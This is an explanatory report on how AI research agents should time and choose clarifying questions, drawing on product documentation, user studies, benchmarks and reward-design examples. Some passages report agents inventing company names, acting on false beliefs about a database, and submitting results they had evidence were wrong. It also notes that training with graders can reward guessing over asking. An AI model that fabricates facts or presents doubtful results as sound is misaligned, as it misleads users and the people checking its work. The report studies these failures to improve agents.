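The agent should also record the user's own words separately from its interpretation. Suppose a buyer says, "We might move in a few years." If the agent records only "must pay for itself within three years", it has turned a vague possibility into a strict requirement. It should keep both, so that it can return to the buyer's words if no battery meets the requirement.

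The agent should also distinguish an unanswered question from a lack of preference. OpenAI's sample code fills in "No preference" for any question left blank, which is convenient for a demonstration. But a real user who hasn't replied may care a great deal, so the agent should record its guess as an assumption.

After recording an answer, the agent should show what changed. It might write, "You want backup power, so I've removed four batteries that can't provide it and added a comparison of how long the others can run a fridge. I haven't changed your price limit." This lets the user catch a misunderstanding early and reminds them of the price limit, which the question didn't cover.

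That reminder matters because Zheng and colleagues found that people may overlook a broken requirement in parts of an answer they were asked about. They suggest showing which parts of an answer reflect the user's preferences, which requirements the system has checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions. They warn that only marking a subject as "covered" could make people even less careful. They also suggest running extra checks on the parts that use people's answers. For a battery report, the agent could check every recommendation against the original price limit before showing it to the buyer, which takes none of the buyer's time.

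### Vague and contradictory replies

If the buyer says they want "something reliable", the agent can turn this into criteria, such as a long warranty and few reported failures, state them, and continue. It needs to ask again only if different interpretations would lead to substantially different reports. In that case, offering a concrete choice will probably help more than repeating the question. The agent could ask, "Is it more important that the battery rarely fails, or that someone can repair it quickly if it does?"

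A reply can also conflict with an earlier one. A buyer might say they don't need backup power, then ask whether the battery will keep their freezer cold in a power cut. They may have changed their mind, or they may have thought "backup power" meant running the whole house. If the conflict affects the remaining research, the agent should mention both statements and ask which is right. If it affects only a sentence or two of the report, the agent can follow the later statement and say so there.

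How the agent stores answers determines how easily it can recover from a wrong one. In Kobalczyk and colleagues' method, every answer becomes a requirement that candidate solutions must satisfy, so a single wrong answer can eliminate what the user wants. APRICOT instead lowers the probability of preferences that don't fit an answer, and later answers can raise it again. This suits a research agent better, because people misread questions and change their minds. But the agent should treat a firm limit, such as the buyer's €8,000 maximum, as a requirement until the buyer changes it.

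## How can users steer the research without being stopped for questions?

Even a well-chosen question may reach the user in the middle of something else. A research agent can avoid some questions by letting users correct it whenever they like, or by using what they told it in the past. These are the main designs:

| Design | Who starts the exchange | Does work stop? | If the user never replies |
|---|---|---|---|
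| Questions before the run | The agent | It hasn't started | The agent waits, or starts on its best guess |
| A plan to approve or edit | The agent | It hasn't started | The agent waits, or starts on its own plan |
| User messages during the run | The user | Only when the user interrupts | The run continues unchanged |
| Questions answered while work continues | The agent | No | The agent keeps to its guess |
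| Remembered preferences | The user, in an earlier conversation | No | There is nothing to reply to |

### What current products do

ChatGPT combines several of these designs. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* as of November 2026, the agent may ask clarifying questions and then proposes a research plan, which the user can edit. During the research, the user can follow its progress and interrupt at any time to change the focus or the sources. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the research starts if the user ignores the plan.

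The editable plan and mid-run controls arrived on 10 February 2026, according to the announcement reproduced in Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026). Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls* notes that before then, users often complained that they couldn't change a request once the agent was working on it.

OpenAI's sample code for developers, as of June 2026, is simpler and asks questions only before the run. A "triage" model first decides whether the request needs clarifying, and if it doesn't, the user sees no questions. If the user leaves a question unanswered, the code treats the answer as "No preference" and the research continues.

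Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* describes a version for developers that was still in preview in May 2026. The agent normally starts researching at once. If the developer switches on "collaborative planning", it first returns a plan, which the user can revise over several rounds. The research starts only after someone approves the plan, so a user who never replies gets no report.

NVIDIA makes a research agent that companies can host and adapt themselves. According to NVIDIA's *Clarifier Agent*, version 2.1.0 has a clarifier that asks up to three rounds of questions, then starts the research with the information it has. NVIDIA's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)* explains that developers can lower the limit or switch the clarifier off. Because the limit applies to rounds rather than time, it doesn't by itself help a user who leaves after the first question.

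Version 2.1.0 can also ask the user to approve a plan, though this option is off by default. After ten rounds of changes, the agent treats the plan as approved, even if the user's last reply asked for another change. This automatic approval may be acceptable for preferences about a report, but it doesn't give the agent permission to do anything with effects outside the report.

The 2.2.0-rc1 edition of NVIDIA's *Clarifier Agent*, a test version of the next release, no longer includes plan approval. The three-round limit remains, but the clarifier should ask only when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It can also ask whether the user wants a full report, a table or a brief answer. NVIDIA's *Change Log* also lists searching for context before asking as an improvement, although the 2.1.0 clarifier could already do this.

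On 18 July 2026, version 2.1.0 was still the latest stable release. By November, NVIDIA's product page described an agent with several parts planned for 2.2.0, including a separate writer. The page describes the agent as able to clarify the request and build a plan, but doesn't mention approval.

NVIDIA doesn't explain in its log why it dropped approval, but another change in the test version may make approval less necessary. Users can ask for a cosmetic rewrite of a finished report, or for further research that builds on it. Checking the plan first is less useful when the report is easier to correct afterwards. OpenAI had added an editable plan a few months earlier, so the two companies don't seem to agree on how useful plans are.

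### What users can see in a plan

A plan lets users spot a mistake without thinking of everything the agent might need to know. In Google's example, someone asks for research on the company's AI chips, called TPUs, then reads the plan and asks for more about competitors' hardware and less about history. They might not have thought to specify that at the start.

But plans show scope better than priorities. In version 2.1.0, NVIDIA's plans consist of a title and section headings. A battery buyer who sees "Prices", "Warranties" and "Installation" might approve the plan whether they care most about price or durability. It would help if the agent added a sentence under each heading explaining how it will compare the options. Under "Warranties", for example, it could write "I'll exclude batteries with warranties under ten years, then rank the rest by price."

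Waiting for approval of a plan can delay the report, just as waiting for an answer can. If nothing in the plan needs permission, the agent could instead show it to the user and start after two minutes unless the user objects.

### Watching the research and stepping in

In *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that users can watch and redirect. They first studied eight frequent users of existing agents. Each user gave their preferred agent a task they wanted to take part in and, if the agent showed its progress, said aloud when they would have intervened.

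These users had three main complaints:

- They couldn't follow the work. An OpenAI user could see that the agent was searching or reading, but not what it was searching for or reading.
- They couldn't correct it. One could only "watch helplessly" as the research drifted from what they had expected. They had to wait for the report, then send a follow-up that started another long run.
- They found it tedious to trace a conclusion in the report back to the evidence for it.

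Pan and colleagues cite product pages they visited in January 2026, so the interviews probably predate ChatGPT's mid-run controls. The second complaint may therefore apply less to ChatGPT now.

Their own system, InterDeepResearch, has three linked panels. In a chat panel, the agent explains before each step what just happened and what it will do next. A second panel shows a graph of the searches, web pages and notes, with lines from each step to the earlier ones it used. A third shows the full text of whatever the user selects. The agent also writes a summary when it makes significant progress or has taken a set number of actions, so a user who has been away can catch up quickly.

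The user can press a stop button at any time, quote a passage back to the agent and give it a new instruction. They can also select a claim and have a second agent trace it through the graph to the original source.

Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a headhunter looking for Chinese founders in one group of start-ups. She notices that many of the web pages the agent tries to open don't exist. She checks the company names against a list the agent found earlier and discovers that it made some up. She stops it, quotes the list and tells it to work through the companies in order. The agent was unlikely to ask her about the names, because it hadn't detected that they were wrong.

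Fifteen frequent users of research agents then tried the system. After a guided tour, each chose a task from a list, such as finding games on Steam that use AI as their core mechanic, and then explored a question of their own. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave average ratings of 4.80 for how clearly they could see the research process, 4.40 for how flexibly they could steer it and 4.47 for their satisfaction with the results.

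One participant said that changing direction was as easy as in an ordinary chat, whereas with Gemini Deep Research they had to wait dozens of minutes before they could ask for a change. Another, who was looking for jobs, revised the search strategy over several rounds. He traced one promising lead to a small forum about studying abroad, which he would never have thought to check, and found more leads there.

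Some participants wanted more control than they got from messaging the agent. One asked to delete parts of what the agent had gathered, and another wanted to edit the material directly. Two wanted more help simplifying it as the number of steps grew.

These results are encouraging for a first test, but the study had no control group. Participants compared the system with other agents from memory, just after its designers had shown them around. Pan and colleagues don't report how often people intervened, whether doing so improved the results, or how much attention it took. Participants were also thinking aloud throughout, so they were watching the agent anyway. They evidently liked being able to steer when they had set aside time for it, but they might not use the stop button in everyday work.

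One participant felt confident that the report was truthful because they had come to trust the agent while working with it. That could be a problem, because Zheng and colleagues found that people check an assistant's answers less after it has asked them questions.

*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) gives users even more control by letting them pause the agent, edit its plan or any of its files, and then let it resume. But Yang and Weng tested it only without human help, so we can't tell from their results whether intervening works better than answering questions. They acknowledge this limitation and that constant monitoring can be mentally demanding.

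One of Yang and Weng's failed runs shows how an observer might help. The agent had to calculate the volume of a container of Freon, a refrigerant, at the bottom of the Mariana Trench. It found two temperatures, 1 to 4°C for the surrounding water and 400°C for hot vents in the sea floor. It used 400°C, and its answer was wrong by orders of magnitude. Yang and Weng argue that a person would have spotted the mistake and corrected the plan. That's plausible, but only if the person was looking at the right moment and knew that most deep water is cold.

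### Who should choose the moment?

The best argument for leaving the timing to users is that they know things the agent doesn't, such as when they have just finished an email or when a finding has changed what they want from the report. They can also catch errors the agent doesn't suspect, such as the made-up companies. Users who are happy to leave the agent alone can ignore the controls.

However, users have to watch the agent to know when to step in. Suppose a battery buyer checks a 30-minute run every five minutes, and each check takes 30 seconds, plus 60 seconds to get back into other work. The five checks take 7.5 minutes of attention. In the earlier invented figures, a question in the middle of a run took 1 minute 50 seconds, so four questions would take slightly less attention than the checks.

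Many users won't check on the research while it runs. OpenAI tells them that deep research may take 5 to 30 minutes and that they will be notified when the report is ready. This is convenient, but it encourages people to leave, so they won't be there to use a stop button.

An agent that asks questions doesn't need the user to watch, and it can recognise choices that an observer would miss. A buyer watching its searches wouldn't realise that their electricity supply determines which batteries they can install, but the agent might, because it has just read the installation requirements. SteER's pauses rely on the agent spotting such choices. But an agent can ask only about gaps it has noticed, and it usually can't tell whether the user is busy.

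There is a good case for offering both approaches, because each catches errors that the other misses. Yang and Weng suggest combining them by having the system alert the user to possible errors, so that the user doesn't have to watch everything. In the Freon task, the two conflicting temperatures could have triggered an alert. But each alert would still interrupt the user, and an alert for every conflict between web pages would soon become a nuisance.

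To compare the approaches fairly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an agent that asks questions, one they can interrupt, or one that does both, then measure how much time users spend as well as the quality of the report. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Yang and Weng attempted this.

### Questions that don't hold up the work

An agent can also ask a question and keep working while it waits. Suppose it believes with probability 0.7 that the user is a buyer, asks to make sure, and gets a reply 40 minutes later. If it stops to wait, the report is 40 minutes late. If it continues as though the user is a buyer, the report is late only when the guess is wrong. While the run is still going,

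expected delay = probability that the guess is wrong × share of the work to redo × time until the reply.

If the agent has to redo everything, the expected delay is 0.3 × 1 × 40 = 12 minutes. If half the work suits both readers, it is 6 minutes. The delay can't be longer than if the agent had waited, since the agent never has to redo more than it has done.

Continuing has an even bigger advantage if the user never replies, because an agent that waits indefinitely delivers nothing. An agent that continues still delivers its best guess, which was worth an average of 7.6 points out of 10 in the battery example.

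The agent may waste some computing, though, and may not apply a late answer everywhere. It can reduce both problems by starting with work that suits either reader.

A question that doesn't stop the run still interrupts the user if it triggers a phone notification. The agent could therefore send notifications only for questions worth an interruption, and leave the others in the progress panel for the next time the user looks.

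Each waiting question should come with the agent's current guess and a rough deadline. The agent might write, "I'm assuming you own your house. I'll start on installation in about ten minutes, and changing this later would add five minutes." The user can then decide whether to answer now, later or not at all.

### Assumptions that users can correct

When the agent states an assumption, it gives the user a chance to correct it without requiring a reply. Wen and colleagues' experiment couldn't measure this benefit, because no user was there to reply. If someone is there,

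value of stating an assumption = probability that it is wrong × probability that the user notices and corrects it × loss avoided.

The guess that the user is a buyer has a 0.3 probability of being wrong, and a wrong guess loses 8 points. If users would notice half of such mistakes, stating the assumption is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 1.2 points. Asking directly is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points, before subtracting for the interruption.

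Which is better depends on how disruptive the question is and how observant the user is. These figures ignore the few seconds it takes to read an assumption:

| Situation | Value of an answer | Cost of asking | Stating the assumption is better if users notice more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the run | 2.4 | 0.2 | 92% of mistakes |
| During the run, before any work depends on it | 2.4 | 1 | 58% of mistakes |
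| During the run, after 8 of 20 steps | 1.44 | 1 | 31% of mistakes |

The agent should usually ask about an important choice while the user is still at the screen. Once the user has left, stating an assumption becomes a better option.

Users are more likely to notice an assumption in time if it appears early, at the top of the plan or the progress panel. Someone faced with fifteen assumptions may read none of them, so the agent should show the few that matter most and keep the others a click away.

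An assumption also has to be specific enough for the user to tell whether it is wrong. "I've assumed a typical household" is too vague. "I'm assuming you own a house in Munich and want a battery installed this year" gives a tenant something to correct. In the Freon task, "I'm using 400°C, the temperature of a hydrothermal vent" would have exposed the error to anyone who knew the container wasn't near a vent.

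Finally, the agent's assumptions should be easy to reverse. If a late correction subtracts 3 points for delay and wasted reading, as in the earlier example, the loss avoided falls from 8 points to 5. The agent can limit the delay and waste by recording which notes and sections depend on each assumption. If the user turns out to rent their home, it can then redo the section on installation and keep the price comparison. InterDeepResearch's graph records dependencies between steps, although Pan and colleagues use it to trace evidence, not to undo work.

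### When remembered preferences help

An agent that remembers its user can skip some questions altogether. This works best for information that changes slowly and matters in many reports, such as the user's country. Other information expires sooner or applies to fewer tasks:

| What the agent remembers | When it may be wrong |
|---|---|
| The user lives in Munich | They have moved, or are asking for a relative elsewhere |
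| They like comparison tables | The report is for someone else |
| Their limit is €8,000 | They have a new budget, or are planning a different purchase |
| They want to buy a battery | They have bought one |

If a memory raises the agent's confidence that the user is a buyer from 0.7 to 0.95, asking is no longer worth an interruption, as in the earlier example.

But suppose the user bought a battery last spring and is now considering investing in the company that made it. The memory of the purchase makes the agent confident in the wrong interpretation of the request, so it doesn't ask. The user would have been better off if the agent had remembered nothing.

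A preference can also be current but wrong for the task, like a taste for technical detail when the report is for a colleague who wants a quick summary.

One remedy is to limit where a memory applies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe two such controls, though for chats in general, not deep research specifically. Since 14 August 2026, users have been able to switch an existing unshared project to project-only memory. ChatGPT then uses conversations from that project but no memories from outside it, and doesn't use the project's information elsewhere. Since 27 August, users starting a temporary chat have been able to choose whether it uses memory. By default, it doesn't.

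A battery buyer could therefore keep one project for the house and another for investments. But this would separate the agent from useful facts as well as misleading ones. In the investment project, it might have to ask again which country the user pays tax in.

Users could steer the research more easily if the agent stored each preference with its date and the request it came from, then showed the ones it was using. For example, it could write, "As in your March report, I'm assuming you own your house in Munich." The user can correct this in a few seconds, but they may not know about a preference that the agent applies silently.

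The agent should confirm a memory, even one that is probably right, if an error could do serious harm. For example, it should check a memory that nobody at home relies on powered medical equipment.

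## How often do current models ask, and can training improve their judgement?

How often an agent asks depends on its model, its instructions, and what its training rewarded. Most experiments so far forced agents to ask, reminded them to ask, or gave them the missing information without their asking. Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 unscripted sessions to see what models do without these interventions.

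Three models each did 100 sessions of simulated office work, spread over seven tasks with some information removed. The models could question a simulated user, who gave the missing information when asked.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Questions per session, when it asked | First question, on average | Sessions completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 1.7 | 43% of the way through | 3% |
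| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 1 | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | None | Never | Not given |

Both models that asked did so late, when an agent has usually done a lot of work based on its guess. But these sessions can't show how much the delay mattered, because timing made little difference on this benchmark even when the researchers controlled it.

Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That seems harsh, because every task had something missing and the model asked questions in half of its sessions. The ideal rate is unknown, but it is below 100% because agents could work out some of the missing details themselves.

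They also suggest that Claude succeeded more often because its questions were better, but their own examples suggest the opposite. GPT-5.2 asked specific questions, such as whether to use the fiscal or the calendar quarter, while Claude tended to ask broader ones about format. Since models rarely succeeded on these tasks even with complete instructions, the difference between 3 and 11 successes may have little to do with the questions they asked.

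### The same models in a different experiment

Pu and colleagues gave the same three models a way to ask a simulated user on all three of their benchmarks, including the one for office work. The models asked much more often:

| Model | Unscripted office sessions | LHAW, office work | LHAW, software tools | LHAW, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 87% | 97% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 79% | 73% | 11% |
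| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 32% | 50% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 always asked most often and Gemini least, but the rates vary so much that "Claude asks 23% of the time" means little without a description of the task. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers counted. Pu and colleagues describe their rates as shares of individual runs, but they also report that Claude asked questions in 167 runs with software tools, which is 56% of 300 runs, not the reported 73%. The higher figure may be the share of tasks in which the model asked in at least one of its three attempts.

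Models that asked more questions didn't always benefit more. With software tools, being able to ask raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude by 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked roughly 480 questions and Claude asked 186. In code repair, Claude hardly asked any questions and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 69% to 91%. So a model that asks sparingly can be efficient in one kind of work and miss most of the benefit in another.

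### How newer models compare

No one seems to have repeated the unscripted study with newer models. The nearest evidence comes from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, whose 300 coding and database tasks each contain several hidden gaps. The benchmark scores an agent's questions on recall, the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that were about a gap.

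It combines them into a single score, Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

An agent can't get a high Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions and finds four of a task's five gaps, its recall is 80%. But only four of the questions were useful, so its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

These are the combined results for some of the models tested in the first half of 2026. A model solved a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

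| Model | Tasks solved | Gaps asked about | Questions about a real gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 18% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 25% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 48% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 49% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 50% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% |

The four models given all the information up front solved between 67% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. Solving a task requires every piece of missing information, so a model that finds half of them will usually fail.

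These results are already out of date. By October 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' ranking with a score of about 80, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 67 and GPT-6 Astra with 65. The summary doesn't name the measure, but an earlier HiL-Bench ranking used the share of tasks solved. If the new one does too, the best score has nearly tripled within months. A model is very unlikely to solve a task by luck when it needs every answer, so the newer models must be asking about far more of the gaps.

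It is less clear that they ask with better judgement. The summary doesn't report precision, so a model could have reached the top by asking many more questions, useful or not. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could train on similar ones. Every agent in the benchmark is also told that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve, an instruction few people would include when requesting a report on home batteries.

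### Missing the gap or staying silent

A model may not ask the user a question because it failed to detect that information was missing, in which case it has to get better at detecting gaps. It may also detect a gap and continue without asking, in which case it needs an incentive to ask.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 short factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The answer to "Who played Annie?", for instance, depends on the film version. The models answered the questions and, separately, judged whether each one was ambiguous. Most models identified well over half of the ambiguous questions, often 60% to 80%. But when asked for an answer, they nearly always gave one, and no model asked for clarification in more than about 5% of its responses.

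This result may overstate how often the models recognise ambiguity without asking about it, for two reasons. First, most of the models also tended to call clear questions ambiguous. For example, a model that labels 70% of ambiguous questions and 60% of clear ones as ambiguous barely distinguishes between them. Second, in the answering test, the researchers told the models to answer directly, which discourages asking. The models were also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the most recent.

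The models asked even less when they received relevant Wikipedia passages along with a question. Su and Cardie suggest that models take the passages as a sign that the question can be answered. A research agent collects relevant passages as it works, so it may become less likely to ask just as it learns enough to ask something useful.

When explaining why a question was ambiguous, the models also cited unclear names more often than people did and unclear scope much less often. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is unclear in scope because the answer could be a continent or a single battle. Missing scope was among the most damaging omissions in the research requests that Wen and colleagues shortened, although they defined scope more broadly.

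### What the failed runs show

HiL-Bench used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures by newer models. It concludes that GPT models act confidently on wrong beliefs, while Claude Opus 4.6 notices that it lacks information but doesn't resolve the gap.

The first conclusion has good support. Between 76% and 89% of the GPT models' reasoning failures on database tasks came from a wrong belief, and having someone to ask hardly changed that share. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to look for "stable economic conditions", even though it had been told in its notes that the database had no such column.

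The second conclusion is weaker. It rests partly on a finding that in 45% of one class of failures, Claude submitted its result despite having clear evidence that the result was wrong. But that class contained only 20 runs, and in those runs Claude had no way to ask. When it could ask, the figure was 40% of another 20 runs, compared with 29% to 35% for the other three models, a difference of one or two runs. Claude may well be better at noticing problems, since it was the only model to say outright that a task was impossible, but all four models sometimes went ahead when they had reason to stop.

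A research agent could fail in either way. It might never consider whether the battery buyer rents their home. Or it might write in its working notes that it doesn't know, then recommend a wall-mounted battery that a tenant can't install. In the second case, a designer could have the notes checked for unresolved doubts before the agent starts writing its report, without changing the model.

### How far instructions can change the rate

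Designers can alter how often an agent asks without retraining it. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about its user and ran it 300 times under each description. Without the chance to ask, it met 39.3% of the tasks' checkpoints on average. The table shows how many percentage points it gained by asking:

| What the agent heard about the user | Questions asked | Gain |
|---|---|---|
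| Sitting with you, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Doing other work, but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Very busy, so interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

The model could tell to some extent which questions to drop. It asked least when the user was busy and the missing detail was one that agents could usually infer. But it also dropped useful questions. Increasing the number of questions from 124 to 186 added 6.6 points, or about one point for every nine questions. Increasing it from 186 to 266 added 2.3 points, or about one for every 35. For a user willing to answer nine questions per point but not 35, the agent did best with no description, when it asked 186 questions.

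Stronger instructions can have a much larger effect. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks, first unmodified and then with added guidance and an extra tool for asking questions. The unmodified agents rarely asked, even those with a built-in way to do so. In some products, the surrounding software discouraged questions once the agent had finished planning.

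With the best added instructions, the share of tasks solved rose from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex responded to being told that it must ask or it would fail, while Claude Code responded more when the researchers withdrew its permission to infer answers from existing code. Instructions that helped one agent could make another worse, so a designer who changes the underlying model should test the wording again.

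This also means that a low rate of asking is partly a choice by the company that built the product. Two research agents that use the same model could behave differently because one company tells its agent to check with the user and the other tells its agent to proceed without asking.

### Questions in real coding sessions

All of these experiments used simulated users. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) instead collected almost 18,000 real sessions of software developers working with coding agents. A turn in these sessions is one prompt from the developer and everything the agent does in response.

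Claude Code, which accounts for most of the data, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Developers interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and responded to about 46% with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work.

Much of the pushback was about faults in the code, which questions about preferences would not have prevented, so it doesn't follow that the agent should have asked about fifteen times as often. The rate per turn also makes questions look rarer than they were. The dataset averages about 13 prompts per session, so an agent that asks in 3% of turns asks about 0.4 questions per session. That is close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate in the office tasks, if we compare the long runs of a simulated session with many short turns.

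Users can also correct a wrong guess sooner in coding than in research. The median coding turn lasted about 20 seconds, and nine in ten ended within a minute and a half. A wrong guess therefore wastes much less time than in a research run, so it often makes sense for a coding agent to guess. A research agent that guessed as often would probably ask too little.

The developers had also chosen to publish their sessions, and other users may behave differently. Baumann and colleagues were surprised to find a much lower rate of agent stops than Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and other companies' Claude-based agents. Differences in users or in the definition of a stop could explain the gap.

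The definition matters because agents stop for many reasons. *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a second-hand summary by Darwin AI, reports that in Anthropic's data, 35% of Claude Code's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and 13% to clarify a vague request. If those figures are right, counting every stop as a request for clarification would greatly overstate how often the agent asked what the user meant.

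### Why training can discourage questions

A common way to train an agent is to give it a fixed request, let it work, and have a grader score the result. No user is present, so if the agent stops to ask whether the request comes from a buyer or an investor, it gets no reply, produces no report, and scores zero.

An agent that guesses always scores something. In the battery example, guessing "buyer" averages 7.6 points, and even a guess with a 0.1 chance of being right averages 2.8. Training reinforces the behaviour that scores better, so after enough tasks the agent stops asking, even when it has good reason to doubt its guess.

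Su and Cardie similarly argue that if human raters prefer responses that look complete and useful, a model trained on their ratings learns not to express uncertainty. The HiL-Bench paper adds that tests which check only the final result give a lucky guess the same score as a careful question. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper compares otherwise identical models trained on different rewards to measure how much the rewards explain models' failure to ask.

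Adding a simulated user lets the agent ask, hear "investor" and write a report worth 10 points. But it also gives the agent an incentive to ask about anything that might improve its score even slightly, so the reward needs a penalty for asking. The trained agent's behaviour depends heavily on the size of that penalty.

### Too low, too high

Suppose an agent could ask ten questions about a battery report. Learning whether the user is a buyer would add 2.4 points on average, and learning whether they need backup power would add 1. The other eight questions, about layout and wording, would add 0.2 each. Suppose also that answering each of the ten questions is as bad for the user as losing 0.5 points.

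During training, the reward is the report's score minus a penalty for each question. A well-trained agent will ask whatever adds more than the penalty:

| Penalty per question in training | Questions asked | Gain in the report | Burden on the user | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

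The agent produces the best report when the penalty for asking questions is lowest, but the burden of answering them leaves the user no better off than if it had asked nothing. At the highest penalty, it doesn't even ask whether the user wants to buy a battery. The best penalty equals the real burden on the user, which experiments with simulated users can't measure.

One kind of error may be harder to detect than the other, depending on what a developer measures. The agent with the 0.1 penalty does best if report quality is the only measure, but a developer who looks only at complaints about interruptions will prefer the agent that never asks.

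If an agent starts out asking poor questions, even a well-chosen penalty for asking can train it to stop before it learns to ask well. Most of its early questions may add nothing, so asking lowers its reward on average.

### Rewarding useful questions directly

The HiL-Bench researchers avoided this trap by rewarding the questions themselves. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model much smaller than the leading commercial ones, as follows:

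1. The agent starts a task with several hidden gaps. It can explore the code or database, and it can ask.
2. A judge model compares each question with a list of the gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the answer and a reward of 0.3.
3. If the question is irrelevant or repeats one already answered, the agent loses 0.1.
4. At the end, the agent receives a further reward equal to the share of the gaps it asked about.

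On a task with four gaps, an agent that asks three useful questions and two useless ones scores 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45, while an agent that asks none scores 0.

The reward still encourages an inexperienced agent to keep asking. If only one in five of its questions is useful, each question adds an average of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for usefulness and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for coverage, and loses 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, for a net gain of 0.03. If the penalty for a useless question were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the average would be −0.13 and the agent would learn not to ask.

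The same generosity would be a problem with real users. On a task with four gaps, this reward favors asking any question with more than about a 15% chance of being useful. An agent that found all four gaps could ask 21 useless questions and still score higher than one that asked nothing. That may be reasonable when a task is impossible without the answers, but a battery buyer would give up long before the agent had asked that many.

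### What the training achieved

The researchers trained the model on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others. Precision and recall improved for both coding and database work, and the model solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa. The paper plots these gains but doesn't give the numbers, and each of the 30 test tasks counts for more than 3 percentage points.

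The improvement in solved tasks is encouraging because training rewarded the agent only for asking, not for solving tasks, and the agent still used the answers.

The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, rather than rules specific to one kind of work. The transfer between coding and databases supports this, but they didn't rule out a simpler explanation. Every task was missing information, so the model could have learned to assume that something is always missing and to keep asking until it finds out what. To test this, they would need to include tasks with complete instructions and check whether the trained model still asks questions.

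### Adapting the method to research reports

This reward requires a list of gaps, each with one exact answer. The benchmark rejects any gap without an exact answer, so it excludes most preferences. A request for a battery report comes with no such list, and the benchmark would reject a preference like "I'd like it to last, but not if it's much more expensive."

A trainer could instead reward the agent for how much the user's answer improves the report. The agent would write one report with the answer and one without, and a grader would score both for the same simulated user. The reward would be the difference between the scores, minus a penalty. This would reward a question only if the answer mattered, but it would require a second run for every question. *IntentRL* trains research agents to clarify the request before the research begins, which is the easier part of the problem. An agent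 trained only to do this wouldn't necessarily learn to recognise a question that arises halfway through, such as whether the house has a three-phase supply.

The penalty should also depend on when the agent asks. Using the earlier figures, the penalty would be 0.2 points for a question just before the run and about 1.5 for one twenty minutes in. An answer about backup power is worth 1 point, so an agent would learn to ask for it at the start or not at all. With a fixed penalty, the agent's only reason to ask early rather than late would be that a late answer helps the report less.

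Users also differ in how busy they are, so a single penalty for asking can't suit them all. A trainer could vary the penalty between tasks and tell the agent each time how busy the user is. The experiment with the busy executive shows that models already respond to such descriptions, so training would only need to make the response more accurate.

### Would the gains reach real users?

The HiL-Bench training involved no real users. A language model played the human and answered each question with either the exact missing detail or "irrelevant question".

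Some of what the model learned should carry over to real users, such as noticing that a request doesn't specify a country, which is the same skill whoever sent it. Knowing how much to ask is less likely to carry over, because it depends on how people react. The simulated user tolerated any number of bad questions, with a penalty of 0.1 points for each, whereas a real user who finds the first question pointless may ignore the second, even if it is a good one. In the customer-service comparison, people also gave less information up front than simulated users did, so an agent trained on simulations may rely on fuller answers than real users give.

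Records of real use could help. Baumann and colleagues propose using their coding sessions to build more realistic simulated users, and others have already done so. A trainer could also look for corrections that a question would have prevented, such as "I meant the German market", and teach the agent to ask at that point. But these records show only what happened after the agent went ahead without asking, so they can't show whether the user would have minded a question, or how many similar questions would have wasted time because the agent's guess was right.

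The direct test would be to give some users the agent from before training and others the trained one, without telling them which they had. The test would need to run over many reports, because the novelty of being asked questions wears off. If users rated the trained agent's reports more highly but gradually stopped answering its questions, the training penalty for asking was probably too low.
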